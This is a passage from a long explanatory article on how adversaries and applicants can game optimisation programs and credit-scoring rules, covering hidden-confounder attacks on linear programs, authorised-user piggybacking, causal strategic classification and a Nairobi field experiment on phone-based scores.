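| C | 0.700 | 200 |
| D | 0.400 | 50 |

The program maximises the winners' total score, with at most two places in all and at most one per person. It picks A and B, whose scores total 1.601 and whose wealth totals 50. If somebody raises C's score by 0.002, to 0.702, the program picks A and C instead. This pair's original scores total 1.600, so the change lowers the original objective by 0.001, or about 0.06%, and raises the winners' total wealth from 50 to 220.

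An adversary with more applicants to deal with can add a small multiple t of everyone's wealth to their scores. With t = 0.00001, the four scores become 0.9002, 0.7013, 0.7020 and 0.4005, and A and C win again. The solver works exactly as before, but it now maximises score plus t times wealth. Let c be the list of everyone's wealth, x the original solution and x′ the new one. Since x′ is the best choice for the altered weights,

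w · x′ + t(c · x′) ≥ w · x + t(c · x),

and therefore

w · x − w · x′ ≤ t(c · x′ − c · x).

The loss on the original objective is at most t times the gain in wealth. Here the loss is 0.001 and the limit is 0.00001 × 170 = 0.0017. The adversary can keep the loss as small as necessary by choosing a small enough t, but then the solution will switch only between options that were very nearly tied.

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that constructing such attacks requires a differentiable program, meaning one whose output changes smoothly with w. Their search method needs differentiability, but in the small case the adversary only has to sort four numbers.

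They do not describe who the adversary is or how the adversary gains access to the weights. C might exaggerate a symptom. A consultant might choose between two reasonable scoring formulas. Or an official might round the scores to two decimal places, which leaves B and C tied at 0.70. Anyone who controls how the software breaks ties can then pick the winner. In all these cases, the past records that the planner learned from are accurate.

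The adversary also needs to know which applicants are nearly tied, but can learn this from the program's decisions. Elmachtoub and colleagues study outsiders who submit made-up cases to such a system and see only its decisions. They prove that if the weights come from a linear prediction model and the outsider can submit any case, the decisions can be enough to determine the model up to a scale factor. Their result covers programs in which each x lies between 0 and 1 and a single budget limits the total, like the one that chooses among A, B, C and D. Cases near a tie are the most informative.

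### The route through Canada

In the second example, a self-driving car has to get from New York to San Francisco as cheaply as possible. The weights are road tolls, and the solver sends the car through the middle of the United States. After a minimal change to the tolls, it sends the car through Canada instead. The total toll is about the same, but the route is longer and the car emits much more CO2. Zečević and colleagues chose a self-driving car because a human driver would notice the border.

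The CO2 emissions, which they call the hidden confounder, are not a confounder. A confounder is a common cause, and emissions from a drive result from the route and do not cause the tolls along the road. The length of a road might affect both its toll and the emissions, but then length would be the common cause. The attack that exploits the emissions still succeeds.

### The household with more solar panels

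The third example is a much larger program, which plans the energy supply of a single-family house for every hour of a year. It chooses how many solar panels and batteries to install and how much electricity and gas to buy, and it minimises the total cost. It has over 40,000 constraints, which require, for instance, that supply match demand in each hour and that the panels produce no more than the available sunlight allows. Zečević and colleagues lowered the price weight of the panels from 0.005 to 0.001 and compared the solutions:

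| | Panel weight 0.005 | Panel weight 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel capacity (kW) | 1.76 | 7.15 |
| Battery capacity (kWh) | 2.45 | 4.78 |
| Share of demand the house generates | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Electricity bought (kWh) | 1,743.06 | 1,013.49 |
| Investment cost (€) | 161.64 | 214.87 |
| Total cost (€) | 597.41 | 468.24 |

The panels' capacity quadruples. Zečević and colleagues suggest that the hidden confounder here could be the risk of fire or of injury to the workers who install the panels. Both risks are again consequences of the decision.

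This is the weakest of the three examples. The price weight falls by four fifths, which nobody would call a small change, and a household that can buy panels far more cheaply will naturally buy more of them. The two solutions are not nearly tied at the original price either. The costs in the table fit annual charges of about €50 per kilowatt of panels before the change and €10 after it, with batteries at €30 per kilowatt-hour. At the original price, the plan with 7.15 kW of panels would therefore cost

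468.24 + 7.15 × 40 ≈ €754,

which is about 26% more than the original plan. A household that checked the new plan against the original prices would see the loss on its own bill.

Zečević and colleagues say that this example differs from the others. They had no causal model for the household, so they used heuristics to approximate an attack, and they had no function to measure the hidden harm. The LP also doesn't give each data point its own part of w, which their theorem requires. They find this LP somewhat less prone to attack, probably because limits on sunshine, roof space and purchased electricity keep any one technology from dominating completely.

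### The theorem

Let φ be the procedure that turns data from the modeller's causal model into the weights w. Zečević and colleagues call φ integral if, for every data point, some set of entries in w is enough to recover it. They show that linear assignment and the shortest path problem both have integral versions of φ. In the vaccine program, each person has their own entries in w, and in the route program, each road has one entry.

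They then make two assumptions:

- Within a distance ε of w there is another cost vector for which the program has more than one optimal solution.
- If w moves a step of size ε along the gradient of some function F, the solver returns a different solution.

The definition of the attack uses a function h that assigns a number to each optimal solution. Zečević and colleagues call φ prone to hidden confounder attacks if there is an h with these properties:

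- It is injective, so it never gives two different solutions the same number.
- It depends only on the values of a hidden confounder C for the people or roads that the solution selects. In the vaccine example, h is the winners' total wealth.
- For some altered cost vector, the solver's new solution has a different value of h from the old one.

The theorem then says that, if φ is integral,

M is causally insufficient ⟺ φ is prone to hidden confounder attacks.

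To prove the forward direction, Zečević and colleagues start with a model that leaves out a common cause C. The weights cannot depend on C, since the data do not contain it. They then use a second model that includes C to construct h, which they say must exist because φ is integral. The first assumption gives several optimal solutions, and the second gives a change of weights that makes the solver switch between them. Since h is injective, the old and new solutions have different values of h, which completes the attack. They prove the reverse direction in one sentence, calling it trivial because they have defined the attacks as ones that exploit hidden confounders.

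### Where the proof falls short

No one seems to have published a reply to this proof, but its steps are short enough to check against the definitions. The assumptions supply most of what the forward direction needs. They already include near-ties and a switch of solution, so the proof only has to show that the hidden attribute differs between the two solutions.

How strict the assumptions are depends on ε, and neither they nor the definition of the attack limits its size. The first assumption always holds if ε can be large, because setting every weight to zero makes all permitted solutions equally good, but it excludes many programs if ε has to be small. For the four applicants, the nearest tie is 0.0007 away from the original scores, which is the gap between B and C divided by √2. If B had scored 0.801, the nearest tie would be 0.07 away. Zečević and colleagues first call both assumptions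 "fairly weak" but later concede that the one about multiple solutions is more demanding than what ordinary adversarial examples require. That assumption is still plausible for large allocations. Ten thousand scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 are on average 0.0001 apart, so a very small change is usually enough to admit somebody just below the cutoff.

The proof also works if C is any attribute missing from the weights, whether or not it is a common cause. With the four applicants, it made no difference whether wealth affected their health, and the adversary could have steered the places by house number in the same way. The CO2 and fire risk examples fit this reading better than they fit the theorem.

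If anything, a strong link between the hidden attribute and the recorded variables makes the attack harder. If wealth followed exactly from health and priority, any two people with the same record would be equally rich, and an adversary would gain nothing by swapping them. The adversary can exploit only differences in wealth between people with the same record, and these are greatest when wealth is unrelated to the recorded variables.

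Integrality does not guarantee a suitable h either. Suppose B and C each have a wealth of 30. Wealth can still be a hidden confounder, the two are still nearly tied, and raising C's score still makes the solver switch. But any function of the winners' wealth has the same value for the pair A and B as for the pair A and C, so there is no injective h. The theorem therefore implies that this program is prone to attack, even though it does not meet the definition. The problem is worse if the attribute takes few values. There are six ways to choose two winners from four people. If each person is either rich or poor, even an ordered list of the winners' values has only four possible forms, so some of the six pairs must share a value of h.

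Ties are also a problem. If B and C have the same score, every split of the second place between them is optimal, such as half each or 40% and 60%. These two solutions differ but select the same people, so an h that depends only on who is selected has the same value for both. One could repair the theorem by considering only whole places and adding the assumption that the attribute differs between the two solutions being compared.

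The reverse direction of the theorem does not guarantee that a program is safe once the data include every common cause. It does not rule out an adversary who steers places by house number, because this person does not count as a hidden confounder attacker. Adding wealth to the file would not stop the attack on the four applicants if the scoring formula still ignored wealth. The strict definition of integrality excludes such a formula, because nobody could recover a person's wealth from the weights.

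A hidden confounder can do more serious damage by making w itself wrong, as it did with the lender's forecasts. If wealthy people were more likely to get vaccinated and stayed healthier for other reasons, the vaccine's benefit estimated from past records will be too high, and the program may give places to people who would gain more from some other treatment. This can happen without any tie or change to the weights. The theorem does not cover this problem, because it takes w as given and concerns only which solutions have nearly the same value.

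The group's follow-up, *Finding Structure and Causality in Linear Programs* (Zečević, Busch and colleagues, 2022), mentions the attack in one sentence and does not settle these questions. It mainly examines how much of a program's structure an algorithm can reconstruct from data about its inputs and solutions. The group studies general LPs, shortest paths and a household energy system, and points out that its experiments find only correlations. Farhat and Elmachtoub and colleagues also attack optimisation programs, but without a causal model, so their results neither support nor contradict the theorem.

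### Whether a defence is possible

Zečević and colleagues call the question of how to defend against these attacks "ill-posed". They argue that the theorem makes hidden confounders and attacks equivalent, so a program is exploitable as long as its model is imperfect. Even if the theorem held as stated, it would show only that some attack always exists. Several fairly simple measures would still make attacks harder to carry out, less rewarding or easier to detect.

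If the adversary changes the weights directly, as in the published examples, an auditor can recompute φ(D) from the original data and compare it with the weights the solver used. This reveals even a change of 0.002, and the auditor doesn't need to know what the adversary wanted. This check doesn't help if C exaggerated a symptom, the consultant chose the formula, or the official rounded everyone's scores.

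The owner can also break near-ties by their own criterion. A transport company that cares about emissions could list the routes within a dollar of the cheapest and take the shortest. It would pay at most a dollar more per trip, and small changes in the tolls could no longer send its cars through Canada. This works for any attribute the company has thought of and can measure.

Auditors can use outside attributes too, even if the law or the owner's policy keeps those attributes out of the program. An auditor who knows the applicants' wealth can check whether the richer of two nearly tied people wins more often than expected by chance. One allocation proves little, since C would win a fair draw against B half the time. But if the richer person won in ten separate allocations, the auditor would have good reason to investigate, because fair draws would produce that result only once in 1,024 times.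 It is hard to know which attribute to check, since the adversary may care about one the auditor has not considered.

Random choice does not have this problem. Suppose the planner chooses at random among all pairs whose total score is within 0.002 of the best. It then picks A and B half the time and A and C the other half. Raising C's score by 0.002 has no effect, because both pairs are still within 0.002 of the best. To guarantee that C is chosen, the adversary would have to raise its score by more than 0.003, compared with just over 0.001 without random choice.

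The draw still has a sharp edge, where a tiny change lifts C's chance from one half to certainty. The planner can avoid this by adding random noise to every score before ranking the applicants. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard choice for this purpose, with a scale of 0.02, A almost always keeps a place and D almost never gets one. C's chance of beating B is

1 / (1 + e^(0.001/0.02)) ≈ 48.75%

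with the original scores and 51.25% after the attack. The same change of 0.002 that used to decide the outcome now moves the odds by 2.5 percentage points, and the noise costs the planner only about 0.0005 of the total score on average. Zečević and colleagues add noise in much the same way to find their attacks. When the planner uses it to make the actual decision, it blunts them.

Randomisation does not make the allocation more equal. The noise raises the winners' expected wealth from 50, when A and B always win, to about 133, because C now gets a place nearly half the time. After the attack it is about 137. B might also object to losing to someone with a lower score, although a difference of 0.001 means little unless the scores are accurate to a thousandth.

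Elmachtoub and colleagues have tested a similar defence against a different threat, outsiders copying the prediction model. Their system randomises its decision only when the predicted weights are close to a tie. They prove that the loss in decision quality grows at most in proportion to the width of the zone in which the system randomises. In experiments with synthetic data and a short-video recommendation task, the defence could make the attackers' copies less accurate with only a modest loss in decision quality. They did not test whether it stops somebody from steering decisions towards the wealthy, but an adversary who cannot copy the model will also find it harder to locate the near-ties.

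## Credit scores that borrowers can raise without becoming safer

Unlike the adversary in the vaccine example, who had to tamper with the program's weights, borrowers can raise their credit scores by changing the records the formula uses. In the United States, some have done this by paying to be added to a stranger's credit card account, a practice called piggybacking.

### Renting a good credit history

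A credit score forecasts repayment from a person's credit record. That record can include cards on which the person is an authorised user, meaning they may use the card but are not legally liable for the charges. *Credit Where None is Due?*, a Federal Reserve staff study by Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), explains why these accounts count. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, requires lenders to report spouses' authorised-user accounts to the credit bureaus and to consider them when evaluating credit histories. This lets people build a credit record even if all their household's cards are in a spouse's name. But lenders generally report all authorised users without indicating which are spouses, so, as Avery and colleagues point out, the people who build scoring models effectively have to treat them all alike.

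Such an account may predict repayment because people usually add a spouse, a child or somebody else they trust, and these people tend to share the holder's money and habits. A financially stable household can therefore put a good account on someone's record and also help that person repay their own loans, which makes the household the hidden confounder. The account is evidence of such a household, even if having the account does nothing for repayment.

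A stranger who pays to be added to an account as an authorised user gets the account's history without belonging to the holder's household. According to the journal version of the study, *Credit Where None Is Due?* (Canner, Brevoort and Avery, 2013), this can help borrowers get credit for which they would not otherwise have qualified. Everything in the buyer's credit file can still be true, because the holder did pay the bills on time and the buyer is an authorised user.

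The regulation makes this hard to fix. Excluding all authorised-user accounts from the formula would end the trade, but it would also exclude the spouses' accounts that lenders must consider. If lenders marked which authorised users were spouses, the formula could treat the others differently. The formula could also include signs that a place was rented, such as a holder and user who live far apart, but this would wrongly flag some students whose parents had added them.

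### How people respond to a rule

Computer scientists study such behaviour under the name strategic classification. In the usual model, an institution publishes a rule f, and a person with recorded features x makes the change a that maximises

f(x + a) − c(a; x),

where c is the cost of the change. If the decision is a yes or no and approval is worth δ to the applicant, δ acts as a budget. Applicants who already qualify do nothing. The others take the cheapest route to approval if it costs no more than δ. If a loan is worth $500 to somebody and a place on a card costs $300, they will buy one place if that is enough, but they won't buy two.

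Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) note in *Causal Strategic Classification* that the conventional framework assumes changing the features does not change the outcome. This assumption holds for rented accounts, but an applicant who takes a better-paid job may become more likely to repay.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, therefore combine the model of people's responses with a structural causal model. They define the improvement that a rule f produces as

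I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y],

where Y is the outcome. If I(f) is above zero, f rewards improvement, and otherwise it rewards gaming. A second definition applies the same comparison to people with particular features x. The distinction matters because the first definition is an average. If ten applicants find better jobs and forty rent accounts, average repayment goes up and the rule counts as rewarding improvement, although most of the people who responded were gaming it.

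### Why rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues use the example of a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. The company's records can look the same whether contributing builds skill or skilled people simply contribute more. The policy produces better engineers in the first case, but only more contributions from the same engineers in the second.

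Their main theorem is that anyone who could always design rules that reward improvement could also work out the direction of every arrow in a causal graph. The proof uses a hypothetical device that takes a data distribution and a cost function, and returns either a rule that rewards improvement or the answer that none exists. Suppose an analyst knows that X and W are directly connected, but not which one causes the other. The analyst names W as the outcome and chooses a cost function with zero cost for changing X and a prohibitive cost for changing anything else directly. If X causes W, some change in X improves W, so the device returns a rule. If W causes X, no change in X can affect W, so the device answers that no rule exists. The analyst can find the direction of every arrow by repeating this test for each connection.

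Observational data do not generally reveal these causal directions, so no such device can work from observation alone. The theorem assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect on average, and that the background factors are independent, which excludes hidden confounders. Hidden confounders make the lender's problem harder, because two variables may then be correlated without either causing the other.

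The theorem concerns a device that works for every outcome and every cost function. If a single rule improves repayment, we can infer only that something its applicants changed affects repayment. Miller and colleagues say their results are not hardness results as such, since institutions can run experiments. They conclude that attempts to reward improvement without causal reasoning are unlikely to succeed.

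### Non-causal features that still reward improvement

A rule can lead people to improve an outcome even if it uses none of the outcome's causes. Miller and colleagues give an example in which X causes the outcome Y, Y causes Z, and the rule uses only Z. People can change X and Z, and changing both sometimes costs less than changing Z alone. With one choice of costs that fits their model, raising Z by 1 costs 0.625, while raising Z by 1 and X by 0.5 together costs 0.5. People therefore raise both, and because Y rises one for one with X, the outcome improves by 0.5.

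Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023), in *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, make a broader case for basing scores on effects of the outcome. Doctoral admissions committees rely on recommendation letters and early papers, which result from research ability. A student who wants better letters can flatter a professor or become a better researcher. In a simple version of their model, students can spend effort on study or directly on the letters. Ability rises one for one with study, and letters rise one for one with ability. If the squares of the two efforts may add up to at most 1, students who care only about letters will put 0.71 into each, and their ability will rise by 0.71. A rule that rewarded study directly would raise ability by 1, but letters may predict ability better.

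This argument does not apply to authorised-user accounts. Better research can lead to a better letter, but borrowers cannot get an account by becoming more likely to repay. The account comes from belonging to a certain household, and most borrowers cannot change the household they come from. Yan and colleagues, like Miller and colleagues, assume that there are no hidden common causes.

### Approving people who will repay in any case

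*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) examines when a lender should ignore features that predict repayment but don't cause it. In its lending example, income affects repayment, while education predicts repayment only because both depend on socioeconomic status. In the corresponding causal graph, the causal features X_c (income) and a hidden variable U (socioeconomic status) affect the outcome Y (repayment), and U also affects the spurious features X_s (education).

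Suppose a borrower repays exactly if

income + u − 1 ≥ 0,

where u is 1 for people whose families would help them and 0 for everyone else. Income here means what is left after fixed bills, so it can be negative.

| Income | No family help (u = 0) | Family help (u = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Defaults | Defaults |
| From 0 to just under 1 | Defaults | Repays |
| 1 or more | Repays | Repays |

The middle row is the ambiguous region, the set of causal features for which the outcome depends on the hidden variable u. A lender who cannot see u will make mistakes there as long as nobody changes anything.

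Now suppose the lender approves everyone with an income of at least 1, raising income by one unit costs one unit, and each applicant is willing to spend at least 1 to get a loan. Everybody in the ambiguous region then raises their income to 1 and repays, regardless of their u. Some people who started below 0 also reach 1 and repay. The rest stay below 0, and the lender correctly refuses them. The lender no longer makes any errors, even though it still doesn't know who has family help.

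If applicants will spend only 0.4, those who start at 0.6 or above reach the threshold. The lender still never approves anyone who defaults, but it refuses people with family help and incomes from 0 to just under 0.6 who would have repaid.

A rule that uses a spurious feature can look better in the old records and do much worse in practice. Suppose that everyone with family help was an authorised user and nobody else was. Let s be 1 for authorised users and 0 for others. The rule "approve if income + s is at least 1" would then have made no errors in those records. Now suppose applicants can buy a place on a stranger's card for 0.2. For those without family help and with incomes from 0 to just under 0.8, this costs less than raising their income enough to qualify, so they will all buy a place, get loans and default.

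Góis and colleagues prove the general version. There is a rule based only on causal features, and a finite budget, such that the rule makes no errors if applicants have at least that budget. The required budget is the greatest distance from the ambiguous region to its upper edge, which they call the max-gap. In the example it is 1. Larger budgets do no harm, since they only bring more people up to the threshold. The proof needs these assumptions:

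- The outcome follows exactly from the causal features and u, with no further chance involved.
- The score that decides the outcome changes continuously with each causal feature and never falls when the feature moves in its favourable direction. That direction is the same for every u.
- Anyone in the ambiguous region can reach a point where the outcome is good for every u, at a cost below some fixed limit.
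- Applicants know the rule, and the cost of a change is the distance between the old and new features.

The first assumption is the hardest to accept for loans, because borrowers at almost any income can fall ill or lose their jobs. The model also treats recorded income as real income. An applicant who forges a payslip can raise their recorded income without earning more, and ignoring spurious features does not prevent this because income is a causal feature.

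The theorem guarantees that a suitable threshold exists, but the lender still has to find it. If borrowers with incomes above 1 have always repaid and some with incomes just below 1 have defaulted, the lender can find the threshold from past records. But if people without family help rarely earn 0.8 or 0.9, the records may contain no defaults at those incomes, and the lender will set the threshold too low.

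### A worked comparison

Góis and colleagues also calculate how two rules perform in a case with both kinds of feature. U is 0 or 1 with equal chance. X_c is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and X_s is spread evenly between −1 and 1 if U is 0 and between 0 and 2 if U is 1. The outcome is good if X_c + 0.5U ≥ 0. A person can change the two features by at most 0.5 in total.

The causal rule approves anyone whose X_c is at least 0. The other rule is the linear rule with the fewest errors in the old data, and it approves anyone for whom

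X_c + 0.224X_s ≥ −0.138.

The first row of the table below follows from the areas where each rule is wrong, and the other rows are figures from Góis and colleagues.

| | Rule using both features | Causal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions if nobody responds | 7.7% | 12.5% |
| Approved after people respond | 87.25% | 75% |
| Approved but with a bad outcome | 16.16% | 0% |
| Average cost of responding | about 0.055 | 0.0625 |

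The causal rule is worse in the old data but perfect after people respond. The theorem guarantees that it is the best linear rule for budgets of 0.5 or more, but in this example it is already the best at one third, where it still wrongly refuses about 4% of people. For budgets just below one third, the best linear rule uses X_s.

The 16.16% arises because people who already have a high value of the spurious feature, X_s, can get approved with an X_c that is too low. Everyone who responds changes X_c, because one unit of it adds 1 to the score, while one unit of X_s adds only 0.224 at the same cost. If a unit of X_s cost only 0.22, applicants would change X_s instead, and about 25% of the population would be approved and have a bad outcome. The damage therefore depends on the cost of changing the spurious feature as well as on its weight.

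### When no income is safe

If chance also affects repayment, no threshold removes every error. For this case, Góis and colleagues examine rules that forecast a probability, and they measure the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. They split the expected loss after people respond into three parts:

loss = incomplete information error + transfer error + entropy.

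Entropy is the randomness that would remain even if the lender knew u. Incomplete information error is the additional loss from not knowing u, even with the best forecast the lender could fit to the new data. Transfer error is the further loss from using a forecast fitted to the old data instead.

A forecast based only on causal features has no transfer error in this model. People respond by changing their income, which does not affect their u, so borrowers at a given income repay as often as before. The forecast does have an incomplete information error, which is the information that u carries about the outcome once income is known. This error cannot exceed the entropy of U.

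A forecast that also uses spurious features usually has a smaller incomplete information error, because those features contain information about u. But its transfer error has no upper limit. Suppose the lender approves applicants with a forecast of at least 99%, and applicants whose true repayment rate is 70% change their spurious features to just reach that threshold. The forecast's average loss on them is 1.39, compared with 0.61 for a correct forecast of 70%, so the transfer error is 0.78. If the lender raises the threshold to 99.9% and the same applicants reach it, the transfer error is 1.46, and it keeps growing as the threshold approaches 100%.

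The lender loses the same amount of money in both cases, because the same people receive the same loans and 30% of them default. Cross-entropy can still grow without limit while the share of bad loans stays fixed, because it penalizes false confidence. For a lender, the more useful part of the result is that the causal forecast stays correct without any knowledge of how people will respond.

### Whether borrowers gain from a stricter rule

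Applicants who care only about getting approved do not want a lender to anticipate their responses. Góis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such a lender approves fewer people and makes approval more expensive to reach, so applicants are worse off on average. But a borrower who defaults may lose a home. They therefore write an applicant's long-term utility as

δ if approved − cost of responding − δ₂ if approved and unable to repay.

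In the worked comparison, where δ is 0.5, the causal rule gives applicants an average of

0.75 × 0.5 − 0.0625 = 0.3125.

The rule that uses both features gives applicants about 0.381 − 0.1616δ₂. Applicants therefore prefer the causal rule on average if a default lowers their payoff by more than about 0.43. Approval raises their payoff by 0.5, so they can prefer the causal rule, which is stricter, even when borrowers who default end up slightly better off than if they had been refused. This is because some people who would have defaulted raise their X_c further and repay.

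The average does not show who bears the burden. An eighth of the population has U equal to 1 and an X_c between −0.5 and 0. These people would have had a good outcome anyway, but the causal rule approves them only after they raise X_c. Góis and colleagues call this "wasted effort". It helps the lender by turning a wrong refusal into a correct approval, but the applicants have to make the effort.

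### The simulations

To check the theory, Góis and colleagues generated three data sets of 20,000 people each and searched a grid of linear rules for the one that made the fewest errors after people responded. As the budget grew, the best rule put less weight on the spurious feature and eventually none. They then tested rules chosen for one budget with a different one. When the real budget was larger than expected, rules that used the spurious feature made more errors, while the causal rule made none if it had been chosen for a budget at least as large as the max-gap.

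When the spurious feature was much easier to change than the causal one, forecasts that used it did far worse than forecasts that used only the causal feature. When the causal feature was much easier to change, forecasts that used both did slightly better, because people left the spurious feature alone and it remained a good indicator of u.

The researchers repeated the tests with incomes and ages from a public credit-risk data set, treating income as causal and age as spurious. They found the same patterns, so the results hold for realistic distributions of income and age. But because they generated the hidden variable and repayment themselves, the tests are not evidence about whether raising a real borrower's income by a given amount makes that person repay.

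### Two ways the data shift

Ignoring spurious features is one defence, but it discards information. Horowitz and Rosenfeld show how a lender could use that information by separating two kinds of change in the data.

If a rule uses only spurious features, people change the features but their outcomes stay the same, as when borrowers switched to black ink. The switch changes both how many borrowers use black ink and what share of them repay. But a lender who knows who will switch can calculate that new share in advance from the old records, because switching doesn't change whether anyone repays.

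If a rule uses only causal features that are independent of the hidden variable, borrowers who respond to it change only the number of people at each feature value. Statisticians call this covariate shift. A forecast that was right for a given income remains right, but borrowers may move to incomes for which the lender has few records, so its forecasts there may be poor.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld built a learning algorithm that uses both kinds of feature. It estimates how outcomes will change when people change their features, and it uses their original spurious features as evidence about the hidden variable. It retrains over ten rounds as people respond to each new rule. On a card-fraud data set with simulated responses, it was 86.6% accurate, compared with 78.4% for a method that accounted for responses but treated outcomes as fixed, and 66.7% for one that did not account for responses.

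An experiment on a spam data set made one causal feature helpful up to a point and harmful beyond it. The method that assumed fixed outcomes pushed people past that point, and 7.2% of them went from a good outcome to a bad one. Its accuracy was 91.2% under that assumption, but its real accuracy was 84.0%. The new algorithm avoided this problem and reached 92.4% accuracy.

A retrained rule that used only causal features improved much less over the rounds than the new algorithm. This suggests discarding spurious features can be wasteful if the lender can predict how people will respond. In these experiments, the algorithm was given the cost function and the list of causal features, and the outcomes came from a model that Horowitz and Rosenfeld had trained. The algorithm still worked when the list contained some errors, and a few wrongly labelled features improved its results. Users fared worse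 under the new algorithm. In the fraud test, their average benefit minus cost was −0.48, compared with 0.25 under the method that ignored their responses.

### When the hidden variable also affects income

The condition that causal features are independent of the hidden variable u is strong. Families that help with loan payments also tend to help with schooling and jobs, so u will often be correlated with income. When they are correlated, the causal forecast is also wrong.

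In the earlier example, suppose that 80% of people with an income of 0.5 have family help, but only 30% of those with an income of 0.2 do. The old records show a repayment rate of 80% at 0.5. If the lender approves everyone with an income of at least 0.5, only 30% of those who raise their income from 0.2 to 0.5 will repay. Both incomes lie in the ambiguous region, so the increase doesn't change whether anyone repays. Income is a real cause of repayment, but part of its correlation with repayment comes from u.

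A threshold of 1 would still work, because everyone with that income repays. The zero-error theorem does not depend on how u and income are related, but the result about transfer error does, and a lender needs that result when no income is completely safe.

### Published rules as a source of causal evidence

A lender can use people's responses to its published scoring rule to estimate how much a feature affects repayment. Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, treat the published rule as an instrument, a variable that shifts the features and has no other connection to the outcome. Economists have long used instruments to estimate effects when they cannot observe a confounder.

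Suppose a lender doubles the published weight on savings from one year to the next. In response, applicants' average savings rise from 5 units to 7, and the repayment rate rises from 70% to 71%. Each extra unit of savings has therefore raised repayment by half a percentage point. Within each year, borrowers with one more unit of savings have a repayment rate 3 percentage points higher, because well-off families give people both savings and help. An ordinary regression would therefore estimate an effect close to 3 points per unit, while comparing the two years gives the actual effect of 0.5. The same calculation for rented accounts would give an effect of zero, because the number of accounts would rise but repayment would not.

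With several features, Harris and colleagues use two-stage least squares. They first estimate how the features change with the weights in the rule, then how the outcome changes with those weights, and combine the two to get the effect of each feature. The rules have to vary in enough different ways to separate the features. The method rests on three conditions:

- The rule influences the features.
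- The rule influences the outcome only through the features.
- The rule is independent of people's hidden characteristics.

The institution can meet the third condition by making small random changes to its rule. If it instead tightens the rule whenever a recession brings in weaker applicants, the comparison mixes the effect of the rule with the effect of the recession.

Harris and colleagues tested the method on partly simulated data about university admissions. In the simulation, a student's background affected both test scores and college grades, but scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, had no effect on grades. Ordinary regression wrongly showed an effect, while the instrumental method did not, and its error roughly halved when the number of applicants quadrupled. They also show that a rule whose weights differ from the true effects can be very unfair. Two applicants may be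 identical in everything that affects their grades, but if one of them can raise a test score more easily, the gap between their predicted grades can be arbitrarily large.

The second condition is harder to meet. Harris and colleagues assume that people cannot change their hidden characteristics, which seems reasonable for family background. They contrast this with car insurance, where a new rule may lead people to change driving habits that the insurer doesn't observe. The rule then affects accidents partly through those habits, so it is no longer a valid instrument.

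The model assumes that the institution sees every applicant's outcome, but a lender learns nothing about repayment from the people it refuses. When it changes the weight on savings, it also changes who gets a loan, so the repayment rate among borrowers can change even if savings have no effect on repayment. To avoid this problem, the lender would have to approve some applicants regardless of their score, or vary its published rules without using them to decide approvals. Applicants who discovered that the published rules didn't affect approvals would have no reason to respond to them.

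## A field experiment in Kenya on scores computed from phone use

Most of the evidence so far on how people respond to a scoring rule comes from theory and simulation. In 2019 and early 2020, the economists Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight paid smartphone owners in Nairobi according to such rules and measured what they did. They report the results in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025) and say they know of no previous real-world test of a rule trained to anticipate gaming. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020).

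### Why lenders look at phones

Many Kenyans have no credit history, but their phones hold a detailed record of their habits. A digital lender's app reads this record, and a model trained on past borrowers turns it into a credit score. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate that 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan.

Phone use can predict repayment because something else affects both. A steady job, for instance, may lead people to make more calls and also help them repay. The job is then a hidden confounder, and making extra calls does not make an applicant any safer to lend to. The same holds if the lender predicts income. Among the participants in Nairobi, each additional call per week was associated with a monthly income about 77 shillings (77 US cents) higher, holding nine other measures of phone use constant. Calling more does not raise people's income, but higher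 income may lead them to call more, since calls cost money.

Some people had already exploited such scores. Björkegren and colleagues recount a 2015 Bloomberg story about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to generate phone records and work out how a lender approved loans. After several months of study, he took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

### Paying people to look rich

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they instead paid people for appearing to have some trait, such as a high income. They worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to recruit 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. Participants answered a survey and installed an app called Smart Sensing, which recorded the timing and length of calls, the timing of texts, which apps people used, and the phone's location and battery level, among other things. The researchers computed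 over 1,000 measures of behaviour from these data.

Each week the app offered participants a "challenge", and the researchers paid them through mobile money when it ended. In control weeks, everyone who uploaded their data received the same amount regardless of how they used their phone. In weeks with a simple challenge, the payment depended on one behaviour, for instance 12 shillings for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. The researchers assigned the behaviour and the rate at random.

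These two kinds of challenge filled the first 19 weeks. In the last eight, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app predicted that they had a particular trait. The researchers had already used the survey and early phone data to set a target payment for each person. For income, the target rose in proportion to income and reached 1,000 shillings at the 90th percentile. The app then used a formula to predict the target payment from that week's phone use, and participants received the predicted amount, with a minimum of 50 shillings.

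The researchers randomly varied whether a formula came from a standard method or one that anticipated gaming, and whether participants could see it. Participants who couldn't see the formula learned only the trait and the maximum payment, while the others saw it in plain words and could try out different amounts of calling and texting on a calculator. Nobody who had seen the formula for a trait later received a challenge for that trait with the formula hidden.

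### What it costs to change a behaviour

The simple challenges served to estimate how hard each behaviour is to change. Björkegren and colleagues assume that changing behaviour k by a_k units costs person i

c_k a_k² / (2γ_i)

cents, where c_k is larger for behaviours that are harder to change and γ_i is larger for people who are better at changing their behaviour. If a rule pays β_k cents per unit, people keep going until the next unit would cost them as much as it earns. This gives

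a_k = γ_i β_k / c_k.

The estimated c_k is 0.035 for sending a text, so a participant with γ = 1 who earns a cent per text will send about 29 more texts in a week. It is 0.48 for making a call, so a cent per call will produce about two more calls. It is 1.11 for receiving a call, which implies less than one more call at the same rate.

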